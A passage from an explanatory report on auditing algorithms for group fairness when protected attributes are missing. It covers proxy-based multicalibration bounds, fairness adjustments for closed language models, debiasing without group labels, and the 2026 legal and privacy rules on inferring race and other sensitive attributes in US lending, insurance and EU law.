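Often the proxy already exists and the developer knows only how often it is wrong. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, show how to limit the damage in this case. Here it is the decision model, not the proxy, that should be multiaccurate. If $f$ is the model's predicted probability of an outcome and $Y$ is 1 or 0 depending on what happened, the violation for a group is

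$$V(G) = \bigl|\mathbb{E}[G\,(f-Y)]\bigr|.$$

Multicalibration is stricter because it applies the same check separately to people at each predicted probability, so overestimates at one level can't cancel underestimates at another.

Let $e$ be the share of people the proxy puts on the wrong side of the group's boundary, and $m$ the model's mean squared error. Then

$$V(G) \le V(\hat G) + \min\bigl(e,\ \sqrt{e\,m}\bigr),$$

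where $\hat G$ is the predicted group. The same bound holds for multicalibration. The true and predicted violations can differ only because of mislabelled people. The model's error on each of them is at most 1, so together they can add at most $e$. If the model is accurate, its total error is small, and even if all of it fell on the mislabelled people they could add only $\sqrt{em}$.

The developer can't reduce $e$ without a better proxy, but can reduce the other two quantities. For multiaccuracy, a linear regression adds a correction for each predicted group. For multicalibration, an algorithm repeatedly finds the predicted group and score where the model's error is largest and changes those scores to the observed rate. Bharti and colleagues prove that these adjustments can't raise the bound if the mean squared error doesn't rise and the largest violation in any predicted group afterward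 is smaller than the smallest violation before.

They tested this on census data from California and on 127,118 chest X-rays. The table shows the worst possible multicalibration violation for any true group, before and after they corrected the model on the predicted groups:

| Prediction | Missing attribute | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Income above $50,000 | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public health insurance | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
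| Fluid around the lungs | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

All three models were decision trees, which were badly calibrated before correction. Two other X-ray models started with bounds of 0.11 and 0.12, and correcting them made almost no difference.

These bounds are weaker than they look, because the violations are not divided by the size of the group. The invented lender's proxy is wrong about 10% of people. If its credit model has a mean squared error of 0.04 and no violation on the predicted groups, the bound is 0.063. But group B is only 20% of applicants, so the bound allows an average error of 32 percentage points for its members. If a group is 3% of the population, the violation cannot exceed 0.03, so a bound of 0.13 provides no information.

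The proxy error in the bound can also be misleadingly low when the group is small. In the income test, the proxy for Black adults was wrong only 4.4% of the time, but Black people make up roughly 5% of California's workers, so labelling nobody Black would have been wrong about as often.

### Adjusting a closed language model

A developer can't retrain a commercial language model whose internal workings are secret, and prompting it to treat groups equally gives inconsistent results. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) adjust the model's answers instead. For each person, they prompt the model to predict both the outcome and the protected attribute. In one task, they ask whether the person earns over $50,000, and then what the person's race would be under each answer. They calibrate the token probabilities on examples with known outcomes and groups, then train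 a small classifier on the calibrated probabilities with a standard fairness algorithm. The classifier can then make decisions about people whose group is unknown.

They tried this with GPT-4o and three open models on five datasets, and the method generally gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than leaving the predictions unadjusted. It was most useful when training data were scarce. On one income dataset, it reduced each person to four numbers, compared with 97 in the original data and 4,096 in the internal representation of the smallest Llama model. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, it beat classifiers trained on either of the larger representations. With more examples, it stopped improving and those classifiers overtook it.

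Leaving out the predicted attribute made the results worse in nearly all cases. One exception was COMPAS, the dataset on criminal defendants, where the language models predicted race poorly. Their balanced accuracy (the share identified correctly in each group, averaged over the two groups) was only 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Another exception was a task of identifying people's occupations from short biographies. The predictions for 28 occupations already revealed sex with a balanced accuracy of 88%, so asking about sex added little.

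### Removing group information without predicting it

A developer with access to a model's internal representations can try to remove information about people's group from them. Standard methods need each person's group label to identify that information. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the text of people's online profiles, without predicting a group for anyone.

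They studied Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where the task was to predict whether other users would find an answer helpful. Let $x_i$ be a language model's representation of a question and answer, and $h_i$ its representation of how the answer's author describes themselves. The method calculates how the two vary together,

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i h_i^\top,$$

and finds the 50 directions in $x$ most strongly related to the profiles. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, the cleaned representation is $(I-UU^\top)x_i$. A simple classifier then predicts helpfulness from it.

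The gap in this study is based on the share of truly helpful answers that the classifier recognises. With two groups it is the difference between their shares, and with more it is twice the standard deviation. These results, in percentage points, are averages over three language models:

| Attribute and site | Original gap | Removal using group labels | Removal using profiles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
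| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Country, English | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Gender, Super User | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| Gender, Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

For country on Stack Overflow, profiles worked better than labels, but accuracy fell from 67.4% to 65.1% with profiles and only to 66.8% with labels. Removing 50 random directions left a gap of 10.8 points, so the improvement did not come simply from discarding information. Shao and colleagues suggest that profiles did better because they contain clues, such as places and employers, that a single country label leaves out.

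The method can only remove what profiles reveal, which may be why it did little for gender. The gender results are also less certain because the researchers inferred gender by matching display names to a list of baby names from England and Wales. Those rows compare predicted groups rather than true ones. An operator without recorded groups would see only the loss of accuracy, and would need a validation sample to learn whether the gap had shrunk, as it did for country on Stack Overflow, or grown, as it did for gender on the same site.

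## Privacy and legal limits on inferring the attribute

An auditor who infers applicants' religion to look for discrimination creates a list of people and their probable religions. Someone who wanted to exclude or harass members of one religion could use the same list, and a more accurate proxy would make it more useful for both purposes.

Errors in a proxy also hinder an auditor more than an abuser. With the earlier proxy for a group that makes up 2% of the population, the measured gap between groups is less than half the true gap, so an auditor has to correct the result. But the proxy finds four in five members of the group, and 45% of the people it picks out belong to it. Someone sending threats or predatory adverts doesn't need to be right about everyone. Keeping proxies weak therefore gives people little protection, although auditors have less need for strong proxies if they use methods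 that estimate group shares without accurate individual labels.

### The dispute over inference

The main argument for inference is that discrimination can continue unnoticed if nobody compares groups. People often can't tell why an AI system made a decision about them, so they struggle to judge whether it discriminated (Zuiderveen Borgesius, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, 2018). In the 1980s, a British medical school trained a program on its past admission decisions. The program reproduced the selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background, which a single rejection letter would not have revealed. Bogen warns that too much deference to privacy can hinder work against discrimination.

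The first objection is that inferring race without consent overrides the choice of someone who left the question blank. Supporters reply that an audit need not affect anyone individually, because the analyst can calculate the gap and then delete the labels. But a hacker, a court or a new manager may obtain the labels before they are deleted. Bogen lists increased surveillance of marginalised communities among the risks, and advises organisations to avoid creating or storing sensitive information that others could easily connect to individuals.

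One alternative is to compare neighbourhoods without assigning a race to anyone. This raises fewer privacy concerns, but it measures differences between neighbourhoods rather than between racial groups. In the earlier example of a lender serving a rich and a poor neighbourhood, approval rates differed by 46 points between neighbourhoods but by only 10 between racial groups.

Inference also assigns some people the wrong identity. Supporters reply that a group estimate can tolerate individual errors, and that a probability doesn't commit the analyst to a claim about any one person. This reply is stronger for some attributes than for others, because a proxy with only male and female categories can't classify a nonbinary person correctly, however much data the analyst collects. Bogen recommends taking particular care with characteristics that are hard to observe and clearly distinguishing implied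 characteristics from actual ones.

The case for inference is strongest when a decision matters a great deal, asking people is impossible, and the audit releases only totals. It is much weaker when an operator could ask its users but finds inference more convenient, especially if exposing the attribute could endanger them.

### Lending in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements it, generally bars lenders from asking about race. Mortgages are the main exception, because another law requires lenders to record race for them. Section 1071, a separate law, requires lenders to collect data on small-business loans, including the owners' race and sex. According to the CFPB, lenders have until 1 January 2028 to comply.

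Regulation B also has a narrower exception that lets a lender ask applicants their race as part of a "self-test" of its own compliance, if it tells them that they need not answer. Regulators and applicants can't use the results of a privileged self-test against the lender. The privilege covers only tests that create new information, so it probably doesn't protect a BISG analysis of existing loan files.

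The best-known use of BISG under ECOA was the 2013 case against Ally Financial, in which the government alleged that car dealers added larger mark-ups to minority borrowers' interest rates. Xin and colleagues describe related cases against other car lenders from 2014 to 2016, and note that critics questioned whether estimated race could support such large penalties. BISG's errors can overstate or understate a gap, so the possibility of error doesn't show that Ally's true gap was smaller than the government estimated. Compensation was a separate problem because it required decisions about individual borrowers.

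The legal basis for such audits has since narrowed. Under the theory of disparate impact, a neutral policy can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended the harm. Regulation B had recognised this theory since the 1970s under the name "effects test". In April 2026 the bureau removed it, in a final rule that it published as *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). A neutral criterion now violates the regulation only if a lender designs or applies it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging a group. (The rule calls such a criterion a "proxy", a different use of the word from a prediction of race.)

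The legal dispute is mainly about ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act's phrase "otherwise make unavailable". The bureau argues that ECOA contains no such language. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could look at the effects of lenders' practices. They also cite ECOA's punitive damages provision, which tells courts to consider how far a violation was intentional and so seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The bureau replies that the provision may refer to degrees of intent. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have accepted them with little discussion, and two have assumed without deciding that they are allowed.

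The bureau also argues that fear of liability pushes lenders to analyse outcomes by race and then adjust their policies to balance those outcomes, which would itself treat people differently by race. Opponents reply that lenders can avoid unjustified harm without preferring anyone, and that approving one applicant doesn't mean refusing another.

Some lenders' representatives supported the change but asked the bureau to confirm that lenders could still use proxies to check their own compliance. The bureau declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The rule therefore neither forbids proxy analysis nor expressly protects it. The bureau also left the courts to decide whether a statistical gap alone can support a claim of intentional discrimination.

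The amended regulation took effect on 21 July 2026 and remains in force while opponents challenge it in court. The plaintiffs in the first lawsuit include BLDS, which provides statistical analyses to lenders, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). They did not ask the court to suspend the rule. The last written arguments are due by 12 January 2027, according to a later Consumer Finance Monitor post (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October, as Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

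Other laws still give lenders a reason to measure gaps between groups. The Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims over home loans, but lenders already record race for these loans. The change to ECOA therefore matters most for car loans and credit cards, where auditors depend on proxies. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, Berry reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

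Some states are moving the other way. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which lenders are challenging in federal court. The lenders argue that the rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

### Insurance testing

State regulators oversee most US insurance, and some expect insurers to test their models for unfair discrimination. Xin and colleagues cite Colorado's draft testing framework under the state law SB21-169 and New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7. Both are part of a wider move towards letting insurers use accepted statistical methods to infer protected attributes they have no direct record of.

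If a rule sets a fixed threshold, proxy errors can determine whether a gap is investigated. Suppose a regulator requires an insurer to investigate any gap in approval rates of 5 points or more. The invented lender's first proxy retains 70.5% of the gap when its errors are unrelated to the outcome, so a true gap of 7 points would appear as 4.9 and would not be investigated. Errors related to the outcome can instead overstate the gap. An overstatement of 29%, as in the car-insurance data, would turn a true gap of 4 points into 5.2 and trigger an investigation. A regulator that sets a threshold for proxy-based gaps therefore needs to specify how insurers should correct them.

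### Sensitive data in the European Union

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans the use of certain sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These data include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Article 9 does not list sex or age, so an auditor who infers them is subject only to the GDPR's ordinary rules on personal data.

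In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact through comparison or deduction. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian law that required declarations of interests to be published online, including the names of people's spouses or partners. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation even if the declaration doesn't mention it.

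Later rulings make it hard to argue that a prediction falls outside the ban because it is uncertain or wrong. In the Meta case (C-252/21), the court held in 2023 that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In case C-21/23, in 2024, it treated orders for medicines as health data even though customers were probably, but not certainly, ordering for themselves. A table of named people with predicted religions, or with probabilities for each religion, is therefore almost certainly sensitive data. It is less clear whether a bare list of names is sensitive before anyone runs a model on it. Names often hint at religion or ethnic origin, but treating them as sensitive for that reason would make almost every customer list sensitive.

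The EU's AI Act gives some organisations a legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Article 10(5) originally gave this permission only to providers (developers) of high-risk AI systems, such as those that score loan applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to providers and users of all AI systems and models, according to a Council of the EU document. In January 2026 the EU's data-protection authorities listed this use of sensitive data among their key concerns, Mondaq reports.

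The final amendments to the EU AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, were published as Regulation 2026/1744 on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they extend the legal basis for "certain bias-detection processing" but delay the obligations on many high-risk systems until 2027 or 2028. An organisation may therefore gain permission to test for bias well before it has to.

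The permission is now in a new Article 4a. According to DLA Piper, it lets a provider of a high-risk system use sensitive data only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't achieve the purpose effectively. An auditor would have to explain, for example, why sending the system invented applications with different names is not enough. One possible answer is that such tests miss differences in what real applicants write. The original Article 10(5) also barred other parties from accessing the data and required its deletion once the provider had corrected the bias. Sending applicants' names to another company's language model is hard to reconcile with a ban like that on access.

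The AI Act separately bans systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to infer individuals' race, religion or sexual orientation. The ban doesn't cover inference from names or ordinary writing.

### What the safeguards cost

Reporting only totals doesn't change the main estimate, because a gap in approval rates depends on four numbers, the approvals and refusals for each label. But if the auditor hides any total below 10, small groups can drop out of the report, such as one with 20 applicants and 5 refusals. Totals can also expose individuals. Suppose the invented lender reports 116 approvals among 180 people labelled B, then 115 among 179 after one customer closes an account. Anyone who knows which customer left can work out that person's label and loan decision.

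A separate audit team can hold the labels so that loan officers never see them. This also leaves the estimate unchanged, as long as the team can link labels to outcomes. If the team has a validation sample too, it needs to see true groups, labels and outcomes together to detect errors in the labels that are related to the outcome.

Running a small model locally keeps names away from outside companies. In Dasanaike's tests, this lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points in Florida and 22 in Lebanon, even when the small model was trained on Gemini's labels. US auditors can also run BISG on their own computers.

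Adding noise to the labels protects people even if the labels leak. Suppose the auditor randomly flips a share $f$ of the labels and keeps no record of which ones. If the proxy originally labelled a share $\lambda$ of people B, the new share is $\lambda' = \lambda(1-f)+(1-\lambda)f$, and the correlation between the old and new labels is

$$r_f = (1-2f)\sqrt{\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{\lambda'(1-\lambda')}}.$$

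The proxy's correlation with the true attribute shrinks by this factor, so the audit needs about $1/r_f^2$ times as many people. These are the results for the invented lender, whose true gap is 20 points:

| Labels flipped (%) | Measured gap (points) | People needed, relative to no flipping |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 14.1 | 1.0× |
| 10 | 9.0 | 2.0× |
| 25 | 4.6 | 6.1× |

The auditor knows $f$ and can correct for the extra shrinkage, but can't recover the lost precision.

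Adding noise only to the published totals distorts the results much less. The usual standard is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can change the probability of a published result. The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the limit, and smaller values give stronger protection. One common method adds random noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$ to each total. With $\varepsilon=1$, that is about 1.4 people. The approval rate for the 180 people labelled B would typically move by 0.6 percentage points, far less than the 3.6 points of sampling error. For a group of 20 people with 12 approvals, the rate would move by about 5 points.

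Each additional table reveals a little more, so an auditor who publishes ten tables with the same overall guarantee may need ten times as much noise in each. The error for the 180 people would then be about 6 points. Someone must also hold the original labels, so this method protects people from readers of the report but not from a leak inside the organisation.

Asking a voluntary sample for the attribute avoids inference but gives up most of the data, which left a standard error of 4 points in the earlier example with 1,000 people. People who decline to answer can distort the estimate more than the small sample does. Suppose the invented lender asks all 1,000 applicants after telling them its decision. In group B, 60% of approved applicants answer but only 40% of rejected applicants do, while 60% of group A answers regardless of the decision. Among those who answer, the approval rate is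 69% for group B and 80% for group A, so the gap appears to be 11 points instead of 20. Asking before the decision prevents the decision from affecting who answers, although applicants who expect to be rejected may still be less willing to respond.
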